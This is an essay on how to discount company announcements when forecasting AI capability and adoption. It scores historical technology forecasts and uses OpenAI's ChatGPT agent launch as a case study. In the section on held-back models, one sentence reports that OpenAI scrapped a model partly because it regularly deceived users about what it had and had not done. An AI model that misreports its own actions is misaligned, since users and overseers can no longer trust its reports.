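# How far to discount company claims when forecasting AI capability and adoption

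## What counts as a vendor claim and how it can be scored

A vendor claim is a public statement about a technology by a company that profits if people believe it, or by one of the company's leaders. Product launches consist largely of such claims, and chief executives make more in interviews and blog posts. These claims are useful to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) because the company has usually watched its system work for months before anyone else uses it. But the company also has a financial interest in being believed, so some discount is sensible. Forecasters can try to measure how large it should be, since companies have been announcing technologies for decades and many of the dates they gave have passed.

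Measuring it takes some care, because one announcement usually holds several claims that succeed or fail separately.

### One announcement taken apart

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which uses its own virtual computer to browse websites, run code and edit spreadsheets. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it could handle complex tasks "from start to finish", such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast, or analysing three competitors and building a slide deck. This is a weak capability claim, in the sense that a single success makes it true. A demonstration, in which the maker chooses the material and conditions, is enough to establish it.

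The agent may not do these things reliably. OpenAI reported that experts rated the agent's output as good as or better than a skilled human's in roughly half the cases on an internal set of knowledge-work tasks, and conceded that the agent "can still make mistakes". Three months later, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published *Remote Labor Index*, an independent test, meaning one that people outside the company designed and ran. They gave several AI agents 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, and asked evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the results. ChatGPT agent passed on three projects (1.3%), worth $520 out of a possible $143,991.

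OpenAI's "half" and the freelance test's 1.3% can both be correct, because the two tests covered different work, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated. The freelance projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours, and many called for video, 3D models or architectural drawings, whereas OpenAI's examples were tasks such as amortization schedules and competitor analyses. Scores also depend on who or what does the grading. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update on the freelance test, an automated judge credited OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 with 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Scores can also become outdated. By July 2026 the best system on that test had reached 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best one at the test's release.

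OpenAI also gave dates for the agent's release. It promised access to Pro subscribers by the end of launch day, to Plus and Team subscribers "over the next few days", and to Enterprise and Education customers "in the coming weeks". It gave no date for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, where customers could not yet buy the agent even though it worked just as well as it did elsewhere.

Adoption means how many people or firms use a technology, how often and for how much of their work. The launch post gave no adoption figure, but The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* reported an internal goal of 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Around launch, 4 million paying users a week used the agent. A few months later the number was below one million, and OpenAI had halved its expected 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost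 75% of its users* attributes the fall mainly to people not knowing what the agent was for or that it existed, and also to problems with speed, reliability and security. The score depends on the denominator. Four million was 11% of the 35 million people then paying for ChatGPT, which would meet a 10% goal, but it was 0.6% of the 680 million weekly users, about 17 times too low.

The most ambitious claim came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote around the start of 2025 that he expected that year's agents to "materially change the output of companies". Even heavy use would not have settled whether he was right, because people can use a tool every week without changing how much their employers produce. In July 2026 OpenAI reported 10 million weekly users for two other agent products combined, its coding assistant Codex and the newly launched ChatGPT Work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s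 agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) cautioned that this was the company's own estimate and did not cover paying seats or the number of agents run.

A system may be capable without being reliable, reliable without being available, on sale without being used, or popular without having much effect. Companies word their capability claims most confidently, but these claims are the least informative. In September 2026 OpenAI launched another agent, Dots, which can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI had said its 2025 agent could do much the same. The wording had barely changed, although the best score on the freelance test had risen about sixfold.

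### Why companies speak early, and why they hold back

A company can gain from announcing a product long before it is ready. Investors pay for future products, engineers plausibly prefer to join the firm that seems ahead, and customers who hear that something better is coming may put off buying from a competitor. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, by Ofek and Turut, starts with the wish to stimulate demand and adds that a firm may falsely announce a product to deter rivals from developing the same thing. The computer industry calls such a product vaporware.

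One might expect the trick to stop working once rivals learn to ignore it. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, showed that it can survive. In his model only the established firm knows whether it is able to market a new version, and a would-be competitor has to guess. Suppose that firms with a real product announced it and the rest kept quiet. Silence would then invite competitors in, so a firm with nothing to sell has a motive to announce as well. Haan found that false announcement can be an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by acting differently, and that the possibility of vaporware can hurt consumers even when the product is real. How much an announcement should move a listener in such a world depends on how often the empty-handed make one. (The general measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than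 if it is false.)

Companies also have a reputational reason not to bluff, since a firm caught bluffing will have trouble getting people to believe its next announcement. But this deters lies more than it deters optimism. A company can always blame a missed date on engineering, often truthfully, and late software is common enough to explain without assuming deceit.

Companies also have reasons to say less than they know. Announcing a product can show rivals that a company thinks the market is worth entering, so the company can benefit from keeping quiet until launch day. This is presumably what "suddenware" refers to in Ofek and Turut's title. American shareholders have sued companies over optimistic product announcements, so lawyers have a say in the wording. A company that advertises a powerful capability may also prompt regulators to make rules about it, but AI labs do not consistently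 avoid doing so. In the launch post for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated the product as a high biological and chemical risk while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. Caution is enough to explain this, but warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises its capability.

Unreleased models are another source of understatement. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns. Anyone who judged the company only by what it sold would have been one model behind. But not every withheld model is impressive. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), OpenAI scrapped Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

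### Overshoot, undershoot and the delay ratio

An overshoot is a claim or forecast that promised more, or sooner, than what happened. An undershoot promised less, or later. For claims with a date, the natural score is the delay ratio:

$$\text{delay ratio} = \frac{\text{actual wait}}{\text{announced wait}}$$

If a company says in January 2020 that a product will arrive in January 2022, and it arrives in January 2026, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 6/2 = 3. A ratio of 1 means the product arrived on time. If it had arrived in January 2021, the ratio would be 0.5, an undershoot.

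The ChatGPT agent launch shows how vague wording makes delays hard to score. OpenAI promised Plus and Team subscribers access in "the next few days", and they waited seven. BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* reproduces OpenAI's post of 24 July, which included an apology for the delay. The ratio of actual to promised wait is 2.3 if "the next few days" means three, and 1.4 if it means five. Enterprise and Education customers got access on 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). That was 22 days after a promise of "the coming weeks", which is on time by any ordinary reading. Ratios suit waits of years better because they make short delays look worse than they were, and the 2.3 here represents a delay of only four days. Some claims can't be scored at all. At the Dots launch, Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product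 "for billions of people someday", which set no deadline.

Open predictions, whose events have not yet happened, are a worse problem because we know only that their delay ratios exceed some value. Suppose a company announces five products in January 2020, each due in two years. One arrives on time, one after three years and one after five. Two are still missing in January 2026. The ratios are 1, 1.5, 2.5 and two unknown values above 3. Dropping the missing products gives an average of 1.67. Counting them at 3 gives 2.2, and the true average must be higher. Including them also raises the median from 1.5 to 2.5, which is exact because they will have the two highest ratios whenever they arrive, if they do. The median is therefore the better summary as long as fewer than half of the predictions are open.

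The same carelessness produces the opposite error with recent long-range predictions. If a prediction made in January 2025 for January 2030 has come true by December 2026, it came true early, with a ratio below 0.4. Anyone who collects only the resolved predictions of that kind will therefore find only undershoots and conclude that the forecasters were too cautious. The remedy in both cases is to take a whole batch of predictions, resolved or not, and count how many have come due.

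In July 2026, OpenAI's user target was seven months overdue and, strictly, still open. The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users, a mark the company had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. Calculating the target's ratio would also require the date OpenAI set it.

Handling open predictions carefully does not correct a biased sample. People remember forecasts that were spectacularly wrong or spectacularly right, so a collection of famous failures will show overshoot and a collection of famous successes will not, whatever the ordinary forecast was like. Collecting forecasts more diligently only partly solves this problem. Open Philanthropy (2016), looking back at individual forecasts about AI, found that about 70% of those in its collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and the people Alexander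 Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A pattern in such data may therefore reflect the views of a few dozen acquaintances rather than forecasting in general.

### Four hypotheses about the direction of error

The simplest hypothesis is that promoters always overpromise. If so, delay ratios for vendor claims should be above 1 in every field, independent tests should show lower performance than advertised, and people with nothing to sell should forecast more accurately. A forecaster could then apply the same discount to every vendor claim.

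Another hypothesis is that the fault lies with people in general rather than with promoters. Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting think tank, holds that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, though Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, finds its origin unclear and reports that colleagues remember it from the 1960s or 1970s. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider printed a similar maxim in 1965, as something already in circulation. His version, that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten, is more useful for scoring because it gives specific periods. Amara's wording doesn't define the short or long run, so readers can usually choose a boundary that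 makes the law fit.

Amara's Law holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein attributes both errors to looking at the technology and overlooking the economy around it. In the short run, a new product has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, training and users' habits, and its designers rarely anticipate these obstacles. VideaHealth, which sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays, won over dentists largely because they could show the coloured overlays to reluctant patients. In the long run, thousands of firms experiment at once and build on one another's results, as when compressed music files led to Napster and its lawsuits, then the iPod, and eventually streaming. The short-run explanation is persuasive. The long-run explanation is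 based on the commercial internet and digital music, which both succeeded, and the column would not have included a technology that failed.

The hype cycle, a chart that the research and advisory company Gartner introduced in 1995, shows a related idea as a curve. Its stages, in Gartner's current wording, are an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) say the peak comes when almost nobody has adopted the technology, and the plateau starts when roughly 30% of the target audience has, usually five to eight years after the cycle begins. They blame the early excitement mainly on the media, and argue that most technologies follow the curve because people are the constant factor.

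The hype cycle is a loose hypothesis, and it is hard to think of a history that would not fit it. Linden and Fenn allow for "fast-track" technologies such as text messaging, which skip the peak and the trough, "long-fuse" ones that need a decade or two, "phoenix" ones that repeat the cycle (artificial intelligence is one of their examples), and some that die before completing it. The curve also doesn't require the eventual effect to exceed the early promises, so at best it supports the short-run half of Amara's law. Gartner sells the detailed charts to clients, so its placement of generative AI in the trough, in *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, is itself close to a vendor claim. The record could at least contradict Amara's law, which predicts ratios above 1 for events a year or two away and undershoot at long range, whoever makes the claim.

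Another possibility is that errors have no consistent direction. Forecasts of new technology would then scatter widely on both sides of the truth, and stories of hype would be familiar only because people retell those cases more often. The right response to an announcement would be to widen the range of expected dates without moving its centre.

The remaining hypothesis is that the direction of the error depends on what is forecast. Promoters might consistently overestimate adoption and underestimate test scores, for instance, so each kind of claim would need its own discount. This hypothesis is easier to fit than the others, because with enough categories one can fit any record after the fact. It is therefore credible only if the categories are chosen before the record is examined. The obvious candidates are the ones in the ChatGPT agent announcement and the discussion around it: capability,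 reliability, release date, adoption and effect on output.

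## Collections of past forecasts and product announcements, scored

Scoring a list published in advance avoids counting only the famous hits and misses. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. They named one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002) found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that fewer than half of them had arrived by the end of the century.

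*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright reached that result. Eight experts separately marked every forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (1), "Okay" (2), "Not Yet" (3), "Oops" (4) and "What?" (5). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts passed. This threshold is fairly strict, since a forecast that seven experts marked "Okay" and one marked "Not Yet" would average 2.125 and fail.

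Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while none of the other eight fields did better than about 50%. The experts' highest-rated forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and their lowest-rated were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright argues that computing and communications were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster only had to assume that this would continue. That's plausible, but the computing forecasts may also have been easier. Expecting businesses to use a lot of computers was not very daring in 1967, whereas predicting months of human hibernation was bold and left little room for a generous reading. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled experts about the same hundred items at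 the time, so we can't tell how surprising any of them would have seemed.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to criticise. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considered a weaker reading of this remark but rejected it, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one are a probability of 83%, so they must have given each of the hundred likelier innovations a higher probability than that. They should therefore have expected at least 83 of the hundred to arrive, but only about 45 did. Some of the promises were also still being repeated years later. One of the hundred was cheap one-of-a-kind goods, designed and made with computers, and Woudhuysen (1989),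 in *Back to the future again*, complained that fashionable design critics were still presenting much the same idea as the future 22 years later.

However, a list like this can't show where forecasters expected too little. It contains only things they expected, so every error in it is a promise that failed, and an important technology they never thought of doesn't lower their score. We can use a hit rate to judge how far to trust the forecasts people make, but to learn whether they expect too much or too little, we need to know when things happened.

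### Dated forecasts and the 30% rule

The Tauri Group, a consultancy now part of BryceTech, collected and checked dated technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) presented the first results, from about 300 forecasts. Carie Mullins, a co-author, had by then led a larger study. Its analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and were able to verify 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

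The team counted a forecast as successful if the event came no more than 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date, which means a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. This test is much harsher than Albright's because a forecast also failed if the event came far too early.

By this rule, forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and longer ones only 14%, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Forecasters who used quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation (continuing a measured past trend), did better than those who didn't. Fye and colleagues also found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen at some point. They concluded that experts are best at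 predicting whether something will occur, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. They found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

The last finding matters most here because it supports the hypothesis that errors have no consistent direction. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Muehlhauser worked, funded a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, which provides a second sample to check this finding against. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) reports the results in enough detail to redo some of the calculations.

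Mullins's team took 761 assessable forecasts from 16 documents, verified 435 and used 423 for the statistics. Only 128 of the verified forecasts concerned technology, and the rest were about population, the economy, energy and the environment. Overall, 36% succeeded, compared with 14% of the long-range forecasts in the earlier study. The success rate didn't fall with the length of the forecast, and was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond 20 years. But the tolerance grows with the length of the forecast, which makes the steady rate less impressive. The window for success is about six years for a ten-year forecast and about 18 years for a 30-year forecast.

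Quantitative trend analysis succeeded 49% of the time, qualitative trend analysis 42%, models 38%, scenarios 31% and expert opinion 17%. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that all the methods beat guessing. That conclusion doesn't follow for expert opinion, because Mullins tested only whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing. Expert opinion wasn't, but with 58 forecasts the gap between 17% and 21% could easily be chance, and the test doesn't show that experts did better than guessing.

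The 21% baseline is also too low, because it averages over forecasts of one to 36 years and the collection contains none shorter than ten. A guesser would usually miss the short ones, which have narrow windows. Averaging Mullins's formula over ten to 36 years gives 25%, and for a 33-year forecast, such as one from 1967 about 2000, it gives 35%. In *The Year 2000*, one of the 16 documents, 12 of the 32 verified forecasts succeeded, or 38%, which is about what a guesser would manage over 33 years.

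The ranking of methods also rests on very few documents for each method. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by Gordon and Helmer of the RAND Corporation, and all 37 qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report. Among the documents that used quantitative methods, the success rate ranged from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for another NASA report, a wider spread than the gap between the best and worst of the main methods. Trend forecasts may therefore have scored better than expert forecasts partly because of differences between NASA's work in the 1970s and RAND's 1964 study, rather than differences between the methods.

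The idea that experts know *whether* something will happen has less support. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the second sample (33%) had come true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 quantitative trend forecasts (67%). The first study found the opposite.

### Are the timing errors really balanced?

Mullins again found that forecasts were equally likely to be early or late. The experts even seemed pessimistic, since the events they predicted happened on average six years sooner than they had said.

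But we can calculate a timing error only for an event that has happened, and 39 of the 58 expert forecasts were still open when Mullins checked them. Nearly all of these dated from 1964, and none looked more than 36 years ahead. If RAND's experts predicted in 1964 that an event would happen by 2000, and it still had not happened in 2018, its delay ratio is at least 54/36, or 1.5. If they predicted it for 1984, the ratio is at least 2.7. Since about two-thirds of the expert forecasts were still open, the median ratio must be above 1.5. Counting the open forecasts therefore changes an apparent undershoot of six years into a substantial overshoot.

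Some of the early arrivals are dubious as well. Mullins dropped twelve extreme errors from the statistics. Nine were events that came earlier than predicted, and five of those had happened before the forecast was made. The RAND experts, for instance, predicted that soldiers would have a light personal rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. They presumably meant a better weapon, but a scorer who takes the words literally would record the event as 42 years early.

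The same correction is harder to make for the whole collection. Of the 423 forecasts, 236 had come true at some date, but a wrong forecast of a country's population or growth rate isn't late in the way that a promised invention is when it hasn't appeared. The data support a weaker claim, that errors are balanced *among events that happen*. The earlier study probably has the same limitation, because Mullins took her tests from the work of 2011 and 2012.

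The second sample also partly tests Amara's law, which implies that undershoots become more common as forecasts get longer. Mullins plotted errors against forecast length and found no such pattern between ten and 36 years. Open predictions weaken this result too, though counting them would mostly add overshoots, which wouldn't support the law. These collections can't test Gartner's hype cycle, because it concerns how expectations change over the years, and a forecast records an expectation at a single date.

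### What counts as coming true

Scorers also have to choose what must exist for a prediction to count as correct. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. A prediction that they would *exist* by 2010 was correct, because engineers had built some, but a prediction that they would be *commonplace* by then was wrong, and they still aren't commonplace.

Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, chose to score forecasts of military technology on whether the technology was available, an easier question than whether it was widely used. They took 81 forecasts, mostly for 2020, from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army marked the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any country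 had a working system that had passed its tests, if somebody was selling it, or if a military was using it even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require wide use because they reasoned that it depends on whether there is a war, which would have to be forecast separately.

The average score was 0.76. On two more flattering measures, 81% of the forecasts were at least half right, and 89% pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. The last measure is very generous, since a technology can be a promising area of research for fifty years without anyone getting it to work.

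Kott and Perconti treated hedged predictions more strictly than Mullins did. Where a source had written that something was possible by 2020 if research went well, they reduced this to a flat statement that it would be available. Mullins threw such forecasts out, on the grounds that "may" and "could" commit nobody to anything. But some of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements contradict each other. One is that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms, and another is that an aircraft will carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft. Two statements about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. Each pair more or less guarantees one success and one failure.

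Kott and Perconti observe that their score of 0.76 is far higher than the 14% in the Tauri Group's first study. Much of that gap could come from their scoring rules rather than from better forecasts. The rules gave full marks for a technology that arrived twenty years early and required only that a proven system exist somewhere in the world.

Scores for product announcements depend just as much on the rule. OpenAI promised ChatGPT agent to Plus and Team subscribers in "the next few days", and they waited seven. Mullins's dictionary of vague expressions defines "few" as three, so the 30% rule would allow delivery after roughly two to four days, and the promise fails. By Kott and Perconti's standard it fully succeeds, since the agent existed and OpenAI was selling it. Someone could therefore make the company look reliable or unreliable by choosing the rule, without misstating any facts.

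Three sets of graders, using different rules on different forecasts, found that people have predicted information technology better than most physical technology. In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about sensing, communications, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044 on their main test). Albright found the same division, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

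### The quarrel over futurists

Grading individual futurists has led to sharper disagreement. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) wanted to judge people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for being right about it. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to search their non-fiction for predictions. Arb went through about a third of it and marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky used the predictions with horizons of at least 30 years.

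Karnofsky leaves out ambiguous cases when he calculates hit rates. The table shows the rates if those cases count as wrong or as right instead. The last two columns leave them out again and separate predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture.

| Writer | Ambiguous left out | Ambiguous counted wrong | Ambiguous counted right | Technology alone | Economy and culture |
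|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 56% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 54% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 39% | 41% | 19% |

Asimov can therefore be right a third of the time or more than half the time, even if the judgment of each prediction stays the same. The last two columns show that the writers were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than what people would do with it. Pooling their predictions, they were right about 51% of the time on technology and 35% on the rest. Clarke supplies most of the total, and the numbers for Asimov and Heinlein are small, but the difference is in the same direction for all three.

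Karnofsky considers the overall record "fine" because many of the correct predictions were hard. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected cars to hover a foot or two above the ground. Of the predictions that Arb rated as difficult and could resolve, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. But difficulty is also a matter of opinion. Arb later lowered the difficulty rating of Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth, and Karnofsky disagreed.

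Some of the basic marks were also disputed. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this incorrect, and a reader objected. People were in orbit twelve years later, so the mark makes sense only if Heinlein meant space travel for the general public. Gavin Leech, who worked on the project, recalls often smirking at a claim and then realising that it had come true under a different name, where a hastier grader would have marked it wrong.

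In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested how repeatable the scores were. He had language models extract Asimov's predictions from a newspaper article and score them on Arb's three-point scale. Ten of these predictions were also in Arb's set, and seven of the ten got the same score, after Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer together. The models generally scored more harshly than Arb. The sample is small, but 70% agreement even after that adjustment suggests that differences of ten or twenty percentage points between published hit rates may be due mostly to who did the scoring.

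Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much bleaker conclusion. He graded futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. He gave Ray Kurzweil an accuracy score of 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Most predictions by others, such as Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, were too vague to score.

These numbers don't directly contradict Karnofsky's, since they are about different people. Kurzweil is a useful case because several others have graded him. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", for a total of 86%. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, as it stood at the time, and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two other gradings, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions for 2009 were right about as often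 as wrong, and those for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right.

The later gradings covered different predictions, so the graders don't account for all of the spread, but they almost certainly account for the gap between 86% and 7% for the same list. Kurzweil's wrong predictions also clearly tend to be too early. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years people's remaining life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. It still isn't, 25 years later, so the delay ratio is about 2.5 and rising. According to Luu, he had moved the date to 2029 by 2016, which lengthened the predicted wait from ten years to thirteen.

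Kurzweil is famous for extrapolating trends, but his errors need not count against the finding that trend-based forecasts are better, because Luu's complaint is that Kurzweil didn't continue the measured trend. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the true figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. He also assumed that the rise would accelerate, although it had been nearly linear for decades. Continuing that line would have given a far better forecast. A motivated forecaster has plenty of freedom in choosing which trend to continue and whether to bend it upwards.

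### Forecasters with something to sell

Luu noticed that poor predictors tend to pick out a few past successes and use them to sell their next predictions. Companies do something similar when they list their achievements at a product launch. Little else in these collections resembles a vendor claim. The 16 documents in Mullins's second study came from governments, international bodies, industry organisations and one strategic analysis firm, and none came from a company announcing its own product. Kott and Perconti's five sources were a journalist, defence analysts, Army officers and a novelist, none of whom were trying to sell the technology they wrote about.

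This limits what we can learn about promotion from the collections. The median overshoot among RAND's experts suggests that forecasters can be too optimistic even without a product to sell. If vendors have a similar record, optimism would explain it as well as self-interest does. If their record is much worse, the difference would be a rough measure of how much the incentive to sell adds to the overshoot.

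The technology company insiders in Luu's essay are mainly successes. He found that Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other early Microsoft leaders had an uncannily accurate vision of which technologies would matter, which he attributes to deep knowledge of the field and the information flowing into the company. But their time frames were too vague to score. Luu also says he added these forecasters from memory because they had decent records, after every futurist on his independent list had done badly. These examples show that insiders can see a long way ahead, but not how often they do, or whether a company would share its honest view with its customers.

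### Which findings survive

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's second study because he hoped to learn how far to rely on long-range forecasts, and he was disappointed. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) gives seven reasons why we learn so little from studies of past forecasts. Forecasters word their predictions vaguely, and even precise predictions can be hard to check. Forecasters also rarely state how confident they are, and they had little incentive to be accurate. There is usually no baseline to compare the forecasts with. Researchers can't tell from these studies what made some forecasts better than others, and it is unclear whether the lessons apply to today's forecasts.

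Some of Muehlhauser's examples of vagueness come from the 1964 RAND study. Its experts predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. He notes that whether the internet grew fast enough to make this true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A clear prediction can also be hard to score. Someone forecast in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, and Mullins's researchers found two sources, but neither had a figure for that year.

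These two objections weaken the headline hit rates most. Neither 45% nor 76% can be used as the probability that a new announcement will come true, because a different but equally reasonable grader might have reported half or twice as much. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, since the same people applied the same rule to both groups. This supports the findings that predictions about information technology did better than those about physical technology, and that predictions about capability did better than those about economic and cultural effects.

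The lack of a baseline weakens even these findings. Forecasters may choose easier things to predict about computers than about tanks, in which case the advantage would be little evidence of how predictable the technology is. Arb tried to correct for this by rating difficulty, but the ratings are guesses by people who already knew the outcome. Still, the information-technology result has now appeared in three collections, and the capability result in the records of three very different writers. A forecaster could reasonably discount claims about what software will be able to do less than claims about its effect on the economy, though how much less is uncertain.

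The evidence for ranking the methods is weaker, because the method may not have caused the differences in accuracy. Nobody randomly assigned forecasters to use trends or their own judgement, and in Mullins's second sample the effect of the method can hardly be separated from the effect of the document the forecasts came from. Trend-based forecasts did better on timing in both studies, but the same team produced both. The related claim that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen did not hold up in the only attempt to replicate it.

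Muehlhauser's complaint about confidence makes the Kahn and Wiener case more valuable, because they are among the few forecasters who came close to stating a probability. Their overconfidence is hard to explain away, since a grader would have to nearly double the number of successes to make their confidence look justified. But this is one book, and forecasters who now give explicit probabilities, such as participants in a 2022 tournament that included questions about AI, may have learned from it. Incentives have also been weak, as Muehlhauser could find no high-profile long-range study that its authors or funders had gone back to check. Hines's *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) does check forecasts he helped write in 1997, but he was grading his own team's work, sixteen years before its target date of 2025.

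The largest gap in these collections is developments that forecasters underestimated or never predicted. Kott and Perconti consider their failure to count technologies that nobody predicted perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and the other collections share it. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal post based on wide reading, gives the impression that educated opinion at any given time massively underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists are better on feasibility but often too optimistic about dates. If that is right, scoring only the predictions people made would exaggerate how much humanity as a whole expects from technology. Counting inventions that nobody mentioned is hopeless, but underestimates can be scored when forecasters have to give a number for a quantity measured every year, as they do for energy. Forecasts that are too low are then as visible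 as those that are too high, and continuing last year's trend provides the missing baseline.

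## Energy forecasts: solar power and green hydrogen

Energy forecasts have been far off in both directions. Solar power grew much faster and became much cheaper than official outlooks suggested, while companies that promised plants for green hydrogen (hydrogen made by splitting water with renewable electricity) have opened very few of them on time.

### How far solar power outran its forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook*, which many planners treat as the standard forecast. Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026) compares a scenario from the 2010 edition with later counts by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The figures are in gigawatts (GW) and show how much power all the world's solar panels could deliver together in full sun.

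| End of year | IEA scenario of 2010 | Actual capacity | Actual divided by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 57 GW | 222 GW | 3.9 |
| 2020 | 110 GW | 710 GW | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 197 GW | 2,383 GW | 12.1 |

In the same scenario, solar capacity reaches 294 GW in 2030. Actual capacity passed that level by the end of 2017, after seven years instead of twenty, so the delay ratio is at most 0.35.

The IEA objects to this kind of scoring. It told DW (*Is the IEA underestimating renewables?*, 2018) that its outlooks contain "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on governments' actual policies. That's a fair point, since a scenario that holds policy fixed isn't wrong when policy changes. But the IEA also published medium-term forecasts, and these had the same fault. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reported that after the world added a record 153 GW of renewable capacity in 2015, the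 IEA forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. Christian Breyer, a professor of solar economy, told the site that the agency had wrongly assumed for twenty years that the annual market would stop growing.

Breyer later helped check every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022. He and two colleagues wrote in pv magazine that the IEA had been largely accurate on total energy demand but had greatly underestimated solar. His group publishes much higher solar projections of its own, so he is hardly neutral, but a twelvefold gap is too large to be a matter of interpretation.

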